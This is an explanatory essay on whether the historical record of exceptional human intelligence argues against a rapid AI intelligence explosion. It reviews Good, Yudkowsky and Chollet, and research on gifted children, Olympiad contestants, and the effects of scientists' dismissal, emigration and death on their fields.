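# Exceptional human intelligence, the pace of progress and AI takeoff

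## What is the argument from history against an intelligence-driven takeoff?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems improve AI, and each improvement makes the next one come faster. The argument for it is about sixty years old, and researchers disagree about whether it can happen. One objection from the history of science is that people of extraordinary intelligence have lived in many centuries, and progress did not visibly speed up when they appeared, so there seems little reason to expect a sudden acceleration from even more intelligent machines.

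### Good's argument

The debate usually starts with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, describes the result as a chain in which each generation of machines creates more intelligent machines.

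Good (1962) had sketched the idea three years earlier in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He imagined engineers who first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, and then, for a small further percentage of the cost, a "baby Newton". They educate it, teach it how it works and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. At that point Good expected "an explosive development in science", meaning scientific progress far faster than any before. He guessed this would happen in 1978. By 1965 he allowed more time, calling it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

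The 1962 essay also has a passage about people. If machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling, Good wrote, the main hope for an explosion in the arts and sciences would be "specially bred men and women" of greater genius than anyone before them. He thought the odds were against a ceiling. But the passage shows what he took for granted, that more able minds of any kind would make science accelerate. The argument from history is an attack on that assumption. An editor's note at the end of the essay already raised a doubt of this sort, suggesting that some problems might be so intractable that even a very good AI would need a very long time to make headway. (The editor's example was psychical research.)

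### Takeoff and the returns to intelligence

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) describes a fast takeoff as a surge to superintelligence within a year, months or even days. A slow takeoff would leave people years to react.

The speed of a takeoff depends heavily on the returns to intelligence, meaning how much more progress results when the people or machines doing research become more able and other inputs stay the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) makes this question more precise with a number from nuclear physics, *k*. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. For AI, *k* would be the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement makes possible. If *k* is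 one half, a first improvement leads to another half as large, then a quarter, then an eighth, and the total is only twice the first improvement. If *k* is above one, each improvement is larger than the last and the total keeps growing.

The speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes. The first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, ran at a *k* of 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons came out with a delay. Yudkowsky notes that with the same *k* and no reliance on the delayed neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

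Yudkowsky sets out three cases. In the "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below one. Engineers build machines as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but the easy discoveries are gone, and each tenfold increase in thinking adds only the same fixed amount to the results. Millions of von Neumanns then achieve little more than one. In the middle case, *k* is just above one, as it has roughly been for the world economy, and AI raises growth gradually. In the explosion, *k* is well above one. Yudkowsky defends a version of this last case, pointing out that the inventors of farming, science and computers could never reinvest their gains in larger or faster brains, whereas an AI could.

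In these terms, the argument from history is a case for a low *k*, and it is still disputed. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that an explosion could compress years of progress into months or less (reported by Stan, 2026, in *The window for action may close*). Naam, writing a day earlier, expected very rapid progress but calculated that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger than current data indicate just to sustain itself. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that AI researchers at large remain divided on whether an explosion is possible.

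### The objection in three versions

The historian Richard Carrier made the argument most bluntly in a June 2009 essay, quoted in the LessWrong post *Richard Carrier on the Singularity*. Carrier wrote that believers in a technological singularity assume high IQ predicts accelerating technology. "History proves otherwise," he argued, because people ten times smarter than he is don't make more discoveries or invent more technologies, and by some accounts they often do less than people of more modest, though still high, intelligence. He gave no data in the passage. He did expect machines to outthink humans within fifty to a hundred years, but he thought AI would simply be how existing trends, such as the regular doubling of computer power, continued.

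In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, an essay that was on LessWrong by November 2011, Alexander Kruel suggested why greater intelligence might not lead to runaway progress. He compared intelligence to a searchlight for "unknown unknowns", things nobody knew to look for. A brighter light reaches farther, but the distance to the next discovery may grow too. An explosion requires the light's reach to grow much faster than the distance between discoveries, and Kruel saw no good reason to assume that it would. He also attributed a good deal of progress to luck, and wrote that even Einstein was lucky to be born when earlier discoveries had made great new ones possible.

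Kruel's claim is more modest than Carrier's. He wrote that we "simply don't know" whether intelligence quickly hits diminishing returns, and concluded only that nobody had shown the probability of an explosion to be "easily larger than 1%". His essay mostly challenges the other side's evidence rather than presenting its own. One of his supporting questions, why no learning algorithm had taught itself chess from the rules alone, is also outdated, since a later commenter under the essay answered that one now had.

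François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, made a longer case in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes much of the essay passage by passage. Chollet mainly argues that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, tools and a surrounding civilization as well as a brain. A person of high potential ten thousand years ago grew up with no writing and a language of perhaps a few thousand words, and could do little with that potential.

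Chollet therefore argued that if the brain were the deciding factor, people with IQs far outside the normal range would lead lives far outside it, solve problems that others thought unsolvable and take over the world. In practice, he wrote, they don't "solve major outstanding problems". He concluded that the environment is the bottleneck, meaning the input whose scarcity limits output however plentiful the others are. He added that science as a whole advances only linearly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson offered "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" as counterexamples to the claim about high-IQ people, in a reply that MIRI reprints.

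Chollet has also criticised the AI industry's present course, saying that OpenAI had set back progress towards artificial general intelligence by five to ten years (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). This is a criticism of language models as a route to human-level AI, and does not address what would happen after machines reached that level.

### The objection as numbered premises

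The three writers differ in emphasis, but a common argument lies behind them:

1. Humans differ greatly in intelligence.
2. The ablest humans did not shift the pace of progress, that is, the rate at which knowledge or technology improves.
3. So the returns to intelligence are low.
4. So superhuman AI would add little to the pace of progress.

Someone can accept the two observations without concluding that the returns to intelligence are low. In a science with ten thousand researchers, one who was a hundred times as productive as each of the others would raise total output by only about one percent. Nobody would notice that on a graph of the whole science, even though the return to that person's ability is enormous. Someone can also accept that returns are low among humans without concluding that they would be low for AI. Yudkowsky does this in his reply to Chollet, arguing that all humans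 sit close together in the range of possible minds.

The observation about pace is also hard to interpret. If every generation has had roughly the same proportion of people like Newton, their contribution is already part of the pace that historians record, and the curve looks equally smooth whether they did a tenth of the work or nine tenths. In that case, we learn little from the absence of a jump. A better test would compare a field that had such people with a similar field that lacked them, or the same field before and after it lost them.

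### Four meanings of "made a difference"

Part of the trouble is that "made a difference" can mean several things. One is that a person's own output was exceptional, as Einstein's plainly was. A second is that the whole field produced more because of that person. Physics could have gained less than Einstein's own papers suggest if he solved problems that colleagues were about to solve, or more if his work gave them new problems to attack. A third is that a discovery came earlier. Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, and without him someone else might have reached it in 1920 or in 1950. This interval is called the counterfactual delay, which is how much later a discovery would have come without the person who made it. A fourth is that the overall pace of progress changed, which would have happened only if physics, or science generally, moved faster from then on.

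People who raise this objection do not all have the same one of these four in mind. Carrier's claim is about personal output, which is the easiest to check. Chollet's remark about unsolved problems is also mostly about personal output, but his claim about linear science concerns the overall pace. Kruel's claim that the time was ripe for Einstein is about dates, since somebody else would probably have made a ripe discovery before long. A takeoff is a change in pace, so evidence on personal output, fields and dates bears on it only through further assumptions about how individual contributions add up.

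A genius can bring a discovery forward without speeding up the progress that follows. This can be shown on a graph where the stock of knowledge grows by one unit a year and one large discovery adds another five. If ordinary researchers would make the discovery in year 30 and a genius makes it in year 10, the lines for the two cases are identical until year 10, when the genius's line jumps by five units. They then run parallel until year 30, when the other line makes the same jump and they meet again. Having the discovery twenty years earlier could be worth a great deal in lives or money, but apart from the jump, knowledge grows by one unit a year in both cases.

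A real discovery may also open a subject and so bring forward all the findings that depend on it. The upper line can then keep a lead for much longer, but its slope stays the same. The slope changes only if the discovery makes later research more productive, as a new instrument or a new branch of mathematics might. The upper line would then climb at, say, two units a year from year 10, and the gap would widen every year.

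Forecasts about AI concern the rate of progress. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, predicts a century's worth of technological progress in ten years, a tenfold increase in the rate. An intelligence explosion in Good's sense requires more than that, because the rate must keep rising as each gain speeds up the next. A genius who only made discoveries sooner than others would have would be poor evidence for such acceleration, but not strong evidence against it either, because no human genius has been able to use discoveries to build a better brain and then repeat the process.

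### What IQ measures

The objection also depends on a measure of how much more intelligent the most able people are than others, usually IQ. An IQ test compares a person's performance on a range of reasoning problems with other people's. Test makers fit the scores to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. On that curve, about one person in 44 scores above 130, one in 740 above 145 and one in 31,500 above 160.

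These figures show how rare a performance is, but not how much more thinking power lies behind it, much as a runner's place in a race does not give the winning margin. A contributor to the Straight Dope forum thread *If there is an intelligence explosion in the next few decades* pointed out that the bell curve is a matter of definition, while the idea that scores have any "fundamental linear meaning" is an assumption. Someone with an IQ of 160 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 80, because the scale has no zero point.

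So "twice as intelligent" has no agreed meaning, and neither does Carrier's "ten times smarter". Chollet's claim that exceptional intelligence does not bring "proportionally exceptional power" has a similar problem, since nobody can say what the proportion should be. Supporters of the intelligence explosion hypothesis have the same problem. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the hypothesis, describes it as saying that artificial agents will quickly become "orders of magnitude more intelligent" than their creators, but IQ provides no unit for that comparison.

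The question of units matters most for the premise that humans differ greatly in intelligence. They differ greatly in rank, but the underlying differences could be small or large. If they are small, a modest effect on progress is compatible with high returns to intelligence. If they are large, the same effect points to low returns. Researchers can still study whether people who rank higher discover more, and how much more, without settling the question of units.

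## Do the most intelligent people make more discoveries?

To find out whether people with higher test scores make more discoveries, researchers have to test them as children and follow them for a few decades. Studying famous scientists in retrospect doesn't answer the question, because nobody knows how many equally clever people achieved nothing of note. The best-known modern attempt is the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth. The psychologist Julian Stanley founded it at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, and it has since followed more than 5,000 people.

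### Giving a college entrance exam to 12-year-olds

Ordinary school tests are too easy to separate very able children from one another, since nearly all of them score close to the maximum. Lubinski and Benbow, in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*, describe how Stanley solved this problem. Children who scored in the top 3% on a normal school test could take the SAT at about age 12. The SAT, an American college entrance exam, was meant for students four or five years older. Few of the children had studied algebra formally, so they had to reason their way through problems that older students had practised in class.

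Between 1972 and 1974 the study enrolled 2,188 children who scored at least 390 in mathematics or 370 in verbal reasoning, on a scale from 200 to 800. About 1 child in 100 could score that high. A second group of 778 was in the top 1 in 200. Between 1980 and 1983 the study enrolled 501 children who scored at least 700 in mathematics or 630 in verbal reasoning, which put them in the top 1 in 10,000.

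By age 33, about 25% of the first group had a doctorate (counting medical and law degrees), as did more than 30% of the second and at least 50% of those in the third who had qualified on mathematics. About 1% of Americans had one. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) found that 14.5% of the top group held a patent, compared with about 1% of American adults. In a later follow-up of 320 people from the same talent searches, 44% had doctorates, and by age 38 the group had produced 392 refereed publications in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (Vanderbilt University, 2014). However, only 24% of the 320 had at least one peer-reviewed publication, according to a later review, *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021).

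These results seem to replicate. *When lightning strikes twice* (Makel et al., 2016) followed 259 equally able children from a separate talent search run by Duke University. By age 40, 37% had doctorates and 9% held patents.

Comparisons with the general public still make the test look more predictive than it is. A child who takes a college entrance exam at 12 probably has encouraging parents and a good school, which would help anyone earn a doctorate. Comparing children who all came through the same searches is more informative. Lubinski, Benbow and Jonathan Wai split the first two groups into quarters by mathematics score. Everyone in the top and bottom quarters was in the top 1% of their age group, but the bottom quarter had averaged 455 at age 12 and the top quarter 620. Some twenty years later, the top quarter had significantly more science and mathematics doctorates, patents and tenured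 posts at leading universities.

*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (2008) tests whether people with high scores make more discoveries only because they get into good graduate schools. It uses data on 1,586 people from the top 1%, followed for more than 25 years, and groups them by highest degree (bachelor's, master's or doctorate). Within each group, people with higher scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication as adults. This comparison may understate the effect of ability, since someone who reached a doctorate with a lower score probably had more drive or better teaching than most.

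### Mathematical Olympiad contestants

The precocious youth study is too small to show much about the very highest achievements, though one participant, Terence Tao, won the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, at 31. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) provides better evidence by tracing all 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Each year, countries send teams of up to six high-school students, who each attempt six hard problems worth seven points apiece. The average score in the sample was 16 out of 42.

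Each extra point was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the easier ones. So even among teenagers who were among the best in their countries, those who scored higher went on to do more mathematics.

Agarwal and Gaule also compared medallists who had a mathematics doctorate with other people who had one. The medallists published more, but the gap was much wider for the rarest honours. A gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as a graduate of one of the world's top ten doctoral programmes. That ratio is based on very few people, since about 0.2% of the contestants, or roughly nine, won a Fields Medal, and only 145 gold medallists had a mathematics doctorate. One winner more or fewer would change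 the ratio noticeably, but it would take a great many such changes to eliminate the gap.

This is hard to reconcile with Carrier's claim that much smarter people don't make more discoveries, or Chollet's claim that they don't solve major outstanding problems. But mathematics may reward raw problem-solving more than any other field, since mathematicians need no laboratory and rarely wait for an experiment. An Olympiad score is also not an IQ score, and Agarwal and Gaule take no position on how much of it comes from practice and how much from inborn ability.

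Agarwal and Gaule also found that contestants from low-income countries later produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score. Those from low-income countries were also about half as likely to earn a doctorate from a top-ten school. Weaker universities and a lack of money for study are likely reasons, though some contestants may have preferred better-paid work, and some may have trained harder to reach the same score. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that closing the whole gap between richer and poorer countries would raise the contestants' total publications by about 10% and their citations by 17%.

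The estimate covers only people who reached the Olympiad. Rich countries had about 15% of the world's population but 64% of the gold medals, so many children with the same potential presumably never reached it. Most of the exceptional minds that have existed may never have worked on a research problem. This matters for the argument from history, which assumes that the past has already shown what such minds can do.

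### Does intelligence stop mattering above 120?

Many psychologists have held that intelligence helps creative work only up to a point, usually an IQ of about 120. This is the threshold hypothesis, and people often trace it to J. P. Guilford. It still had plenty of support in 2005, when 79 university administrators and researchers signed a letter to *Science* saying there was little evidence that top scorers on standardised tests have more successful scientific careers.

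*Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (Wai and Brown, 2021) reviewed the research and found little support for a threshold. Several of the studies in favour had small samples, and their estimates of the threshold differed. Larger studies mostly found none. Guilford himself looked for one and did not find it. Some evidence does support the weaker idea that people with below-average reasoning ability in childhood rarely achieve much creatively, while high reasoning ability does not guarantee creative achievement.

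Lubinski and Benbow, who argue that no threshold exists, run the study of precocious youth, and Wai helped produce some of its results. Reassuringly, Agarwal and Gaule, economists who had no part in that study, see the same steady rise among Olympiad contestants.

Still, the relationship between test scores and creative achievement is weak. Wai and Brown cite a meta-analysis, a study that pools many earlier ones, which found a correlation of 0.16 overall and 0.19 for science. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Most of the pooled studies relied on people's own reports of their achievements, and the true correlation may be somewhat higher. But at a correlation of 0.2, test scores account for only 4% of the variation in achievement.

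Ability can account for only 4% of the variation in achievement and still produce a fiftyfold gap. If ability and achievement both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.2, people in the top 1 in 10,000 for ability are on average only modestly above the middle in achievement, and many are below it. But about 10 in 1,000 of them reach a level of achievement that only 1 in 1,000 people in the whole population reach, which makes them about ten times as likely to reach it. For a one-in-a-million level of achievement, they are about 27 times as likely. This happens because a small shift in the average of a bell curve changes the proportion of people far out in the tail much more than the proportion near the middle.

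The same model also implies that people of very high ability make up only a small share of the top achievers, however good their individual odds, because there are so few of them. With a correlation of 0.2, roughly nine in ten of the one-in-a-million achievers would fall outside the top 1% for ability. A stronger correlation would lower that proportion, but a researcher who selected only children with very high scores could still miss most future top achievers.

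### Terman's missing laureates

Lewis Terman, a Stanford psychologist, began following 1,528 high-scoring children in the early 1920s. *Developmental and Cognitive Characteristics of "High-Level Potentialities" (Highly Gifted) Children* gives their average IQ as 150, with a range from 135 to 200. Many did well in life, but none won a Nobel Prize. Two children whom Terman tested and rejected, Luis Alvarez and William Shockley, later won the prize in physics. Nautilus presents this as a failure of the idea that intelligence tests can identify future high achievers, and adds that intelligence did not separate the children in the study who later succeeded from those who didn't.

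Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020), in *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold*, attribute the lack of Nobel laureates in Terman's group to the rarity of the prize and Terman's high IQ cutoff. A rough calculation supports this explanation. If one person in a million wins a science Nobel, and Terman's children were a hundred times as likely to win as anyone else, the expected number of winners among 1,528 of them is about 0.15, and a group like that would contain no winners six times out of seven. Terman's result is therefore almost no evidence against a large effect of intelligence, and it isn't evidence for one either.

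The choice of test may also have mattered. Lubinski and Benbow point out that Terman used a very verbal IQ test and say that a mathematical one would "undoubtedly" have picked out both Alvarez and Shockley. That is a reasonable guess, but neither boy took such a test. The two rejections do show that one childhood IQ score can badly underrate a future physicist.

### Schooling, interests and hours

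The strongest evidence for the other side comes from Finland, where the army tests the intelligence of its conscripts. *Living the American Dream in Finland* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2016) matched those scores with census and patent records to see who became an inventor. In its preliminary analysis, education accounted for 81.7% of the explained variation and IQ for only 16.8%. A later version found a link between visuospatial IQ and inventing that Agarwal and Gaule describe as statistically significant but relatively weak.

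The 81.7% is a share of only the explained variation, and most of the variation in who holds a patent remains unexplained. Education is also partly a result of intelligence, because people who find schoolwork easy tend to stay in school longer. If a high IQ helps someone into an engineering degree and the degree leads to a patent, a calculation like this one attributes the patent mainly to the degree. The precocious youth researchers compared people with the same level of degree and still found that ability mattered.

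But schooling has an effect of its own. In a later paper, *Parental Education and Invention*, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues used data on 1.45 million Finns to test whether having better-educated parents makes people more likely to invent. Educated parents may also pass on ability, so the researchers looked at how far the parents had lived from the nearest university. Distance affects whether someone gets a degree but should have little to do with how clever they are. The researchers found that parents' education had a large effect on a child's chance of becoming an inventor.

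The effect of opportunity is even clearer among the women in these studies. In Terman's sample, 27% of the men and 4% of the women earned doctorates. In the first two precocious youth groups, which began half a century later, the figures were 28% and 24%, according to Lubinski and colleagues. A change in women's intelligence could not plausibly explain the sixfold rise in their rate. This supports Chollet's point that a brain needs the right surroundings, but differences in ability can still be important even when surroundings matter enormously.

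Interests matter too. Fewer than half of the top 1 in 10,000 became scientists, engineers or university teachers, and many of the others went into law, medicine or business. The precocious youth study also follows several hundred people who were starting doctorates at leading American science and engineering departments in 1992. Only a minority of them had taken the SAT at 13, and those who had were on average just above the 1-in-200 level in mathematics. Yet 26.6% of the graduate students followed up had earned a patent by their mid-thirties, compared with 19.0% of the 1-in-10,000 group who had qualified on mathematics. The graduate students had already chosen technical careers and trained for them, which seems to have mattered more than higher test scores.

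When researchers surveyed these graduate students again at 50, the ones who had become leaders in science had been more interested in science and less interested in other things, and had put more time into their work. Working hours vary a lot even among very able people. Men in the top 1 in 10,000 averaged 47.8 hours a week in their mid-thirties, and given the spread in their hours, about a third would have worked fewer than 37 or more than 59. Success probably also causes some of the long hours, since a researcher whose experiments are going well has more reason to stay late.

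*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) found that outstanding young performers and world-class adults are largely different people. It drew on 19 studies of 34,000 high achievers, including Nobel laureates, chess players and Olympic champions (Fortune, 2026). Brooke Macnamara, a co-author, told Purdue University that Nobel laureates had fewer citations than unsuccessful nominees early in their careers, but more later on. The laureates were also more likely than winners of national awards to have worked in other disciplines.

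These results contradict the studies of gifted children less than they seem to. The negative link between early and later performance appears among people who all reached the top. Laureates who started slowly must have made up for it somehow to be in the sample, so slow starters in such a group will tend to have other strengths. Early career performance is also different from intelligence. Still, the results suggest that breadth and patience, which a test at age 12 doesn't measure, help at the highest level.

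### How unequal scientific output is

In 1926 the American statistician Alfred Lotka counted how many papers individual chemists and physicists had published. For every 100 authors with a single paper, he found about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. In general, the number of authors with *n* papers was about 1/*n*² of the number with one, a pattern now known as Lotka's law.

If a field follows Lotka's law, with 10,000 people who have written one paper each and nobody who has written more than 100, it has about 16,350 authors and 51,900 papers. The people with one paper make up 61% of the authors and wrote 19% of the papers. About 950 people, or 6% of the authors, wrote ten or more papers each, and together they wrote 45% of the papers.

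IQ scores are nowhere near this unequal, so output can't simply be proportional to IQ. Shockley offered an explanation in 1957. He listed eight steps in publishing a paper, including finding a good problem, making progress on it, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop, and writing it up. If skills at these steps multiply together, a person who is 50% better at all eight will produce about 25 times as much (1.5⁸). Intelligence would help with some of the steps and persistence with others. On this account, a moderate advantage in ability can lead to a very large advantage in output, but only for people who are not held back at another step. Luck makes output across careers even more unequal.

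The imaginary field would not necessarily lose 45% of its progress without its 950 busiest authors. A paper count weights a trivial result and a great one equally. It also gives full credit to whoever publishes first, even if a rival would have published the same thing a few months later. The problem is worse with prizes, because their number is fixed. The International Mathematical Union awards at most four Fields Medals every four years. If every Olympiad gold medallist had become a banker, the Union would still have given medals to other people, and the prize records would show no loss.

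Agarwal and Gaule believe that other mathematicians could not easily replace the work lost when talented people leave the subject. They may well be right, but their main evidence compares individuals and does not measure the world's total output of mathematics. They acknowledge that newcomers could take jobs that other mathematicians would have filled, which would cancel part of the gain. They also acknowledge that newcomers could teach their colleagues, which would make the true gain larger than a count of the newcomers' own papers.

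## What happens to a field when its best scientists leave, arrive or die?

Agarwal and Gaule believe that other mathematicians could not easily replace lost talent. That is a claim about a whole field, so the careers of individuals can't settle it. Comparing strong universities with weak ones can't settle it either, because able scientists choose where they work. In the 1920s the physicists Max Born, James Franck and Werner Heisenberg all worked at Göttingen, and the university attracted Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Eugene Wigner from abroad. It is hard to separate Göttingen's effect on these physicists from their effect on Göttingen. Strong departments also attract money for laboratories, which raises their output.

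A fairer test requires scientists to leave or arrive for reasons unrelated to how well their department or subject is doing. Economists therefore look for natural experiments, which are events outside researchers' control that change one factor for some people or places but not others. Persecution, war, the collapse of a state and sudden death have all provided such experiments.

### Dismissals and bombs in German universities

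In April 1933, the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jews and the "politically unreliable" from the civil service, which included most university professors. One Jewish grandparent was enough for dismissal. The government extended the law to Austria after annexing it in 1938. By 1940, about 15% of physicists, 14% of chemists and 19% of mathematicians at German and Austrian universities had lost their posts.

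*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the effects of these dismissals with those of the Allied bombing of university buildings in the Second World War. Both hit departments very unevenly. Heidelberg lost 60% of its mathematicians to the dismissals, almost 10% of its chemists and none of its physicists. The Allies never listed universities as targets, and their bombs were so inaccurate that chance largely determined which buildings in a city burned.

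An earlier draft, Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2012), describes the data, which cover 105 physics, chemistry and mathematics departments at seven dates between 1926 and 1980. For each date, Waldinger counted the papers each department's members had published in leading journals over about five years, then checked whether departments with more dismissals or more bomb damage had fallen behind the others.

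The average department had only about ten scientists, so losing 10% of them meant losing roughly one person. That loss lowered a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations, and the gap was still there in 1980, almost fifty years later. Losing 10% of its buildings lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and bombed departments had caught up by 1961. If output across departments followed a bell curve, the loss of scientists would move a department from 50th place in a hundred to about 58th, and the loss of buildings would move it to 52nd.

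Losing a scientist from the top 5% lowered a department's long-run output by between 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations, roughly four to eight times as much as losing a scientist of any rank. This is some of the best evidence that the gap between leading and ordinary scientists is large, because the government did not choose its victims based on how well their departments were doing.

Losing 10% of the people is not equivalent to losing 10% of the buildings, however, because the dismissed scientists were much better than average. The dismissed physicists made up 15% of the profession but had received 64% of the citations to its earlier papers in leading journals. Mathematicians can also work without a laboratory, and most universities had finished rebuilding by the end of the 1950s. Waldinger cautions that buildings and machines may matter more now, because research relies much more on expensive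 equipment such as particle accelerators.

Waldinger estimated that the affected departments lost 9,576 papers in leading journals between 1933 and 1980 because of the dismissals, about a third of their output. Bombing led to a loss of 1,028 papers between 1944 and 1980, or about 6%. But these totals are based on the assumption that the unaffected departments show what would have happened without the dismissals. If a promising young physicist went to Heidelberg, where the physics department had lost nobody, instead of Göttingen, Göttingen's output would fall and Heidelberg's would rise. The gap between them would widen even though German physics had lost nothing, making the estimate too high. The estimate could also be too low, if the dismissals made the whole country less attractive to scientists and so held back the unaffected departments too.

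### Colleagues, coauthors and students

In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger (2009) followed the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts, up to 1938. He found no sign that they became less productive when they lost good colleagues in their own department, even when he counted only colleagues in the same specialty, such as theoretical physics. His results therefore don't support the explanation that the gap lasted because the remaining scientists did worse work without their brilliant colleagues.

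Losing a coauthor of average quality made the average physicist about 13% less productive and the average chemist 16.5% less productive, and the drop was larger if the coauthor was better than average. Scientists who had not written anything with the dismissed coauthor in the previous four years did not become less productive. Many coauthors worked at different universities and kept in touch by letter, which helps explain why a department could lose several people without much effect on those who stayed.

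Doctoral students suffered much more. In *Quality Matters* (2010), Waldinger used the dismissals of mathematics professors to measure how the quality of professors affects their students. When the quality of a department's professors was one standard deviation higher, its students were 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal and 10 points more likely to become full professors. Students of highly cited professors lost the most, according to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010). Waldinger's *Peer Effects in Science* suggests that the local department matters more to young researchers because they don't yet belong to a professional network outside it.

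So the departments stayed weak because of their size and their hiring, not because the survivors wrote worse papers. Waldinger found that hiring mattered more than size, as the quality of the people they hired fell permanently, especially after they lost high-quality scientists. Good scientists attract others, so a department that loses them finds it harder to recruit. This explains how one person's departure could still affect a department decades later, but it also makes the results harder to interpret. Recruits who turned down a weakened department presumably worked somewhere else, so the effect of losing a star is partly a change in where good scientists work and only partly a change in how much good science they do.

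### Where the scientists went

Most of the dismissed scientists emigrated, and most found university posts abroad, mainly in the United States, Britain, Turkey, Switzerland and what is now Israel. Other countries therefore gained some of what Germany lost.

Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger measured part of that gain in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014). They compared American chemistry patents in the research fields of émigré chemists with those in the fields of other German chemists, who had not come to the United States. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields relative to the others. Émigrés may have gone where their specialty was already growing, so the researchers repeated the comparison using the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, and again found a substantial increase.

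The extra patents came mostly from people new to these fields. American inventors who already worked in them did not become much more productive. This fits the German evidence, which showed a large effect on recruitment but little effect on existing colleagues. A chemist who took up an émigré's subject might otherwise have invented something else, so the gain for American chemistry as a whole could have been a good deal smaller than the 31% gain in those fields.

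The Soviet mathematicians who came to the United States after 1992 harmed the careers of Americans who worked on the same subjects. Soviet mathematics had developed largely apart from the West and was especially strong in certain subjects, such as differential equations. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), by George Borjas and Kirk Doran, compares Americans whose research overlapped with the newcomers' with Americans who worked on other subjects. The first group published less, and their chances of writing a very highly cited paper fell. They were also more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or stop publishing. This is evidence against the idea that brilliant new colleagues make everyone better, because the first group should then have gained the most.

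Economists call it crowding out when newcomers take jobs, funding or attention that others would have had. The Soviet mathematicians' papers roughly made up for those the Americans no longer wrote, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the total had grown much. This may be partly because they counted papers, since journals print a limited number and a better paper often replaces a worse one. But the Americans' careers did suffer, because American universities had a limited number of posts in mathematics and did not add enough to match the excellent applicants arriving from Moscow.

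Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018), in *Does Scientist Immigration Harm US Science?*, raise the same concern about foreign scientists in general, who enlarge the workforce but may displace others. How much this concern applies to AI depends on which resources are scarce. An AI system doesn't need a professorship, so it could add to research without taking anyone's post, but it could still compete with human researchers for funding or readers.

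The dismissals may also have contributed only mildly to the shift in scientific leadership from Germany to the United States. Waldinger notes in his 2009 paper that careful quantitative work, including a study by the economist Bruce Weinberg, found this, although many popular accounts blame the dismissals for Germany's decline. Losing its best people can badly damage a department even if the national trend has mostly other causes.

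### When a leading scientist dies

Scientists' early deaths are a better guide than emigration to how much science as a whole depends on particular people, because scientists who emigrate can still do research elsewhere. The economist Pierre Azoulay and his colleagues have written two papers on early deaths in the American life sciences, each on a different question.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) examined what happened to the coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active, at an average age of 57. It covered about 5,300 pairs of a deceased scientist and a surviving coauthor, and compared the coauthors with similar researchers whose own eminent collaborator was still alive. After the death, the coauthors' output, adjusted for journal quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover.

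The coauthors who lost most were those whose research topics were closest to the star's. Coauthors did not lose more when the star had sat on a panel that awarded federal grants or had been especially well connected, which suggests that stars did not help them mainly by getting them grants and introductions. Whether they had worked at the same institution as the star made no difference either, which agrees with Waldinger's finding about local colleagues. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the coauthors had largely lost a source of ideas, though they could not rule out every kind of favour, such as influence with journal editors.

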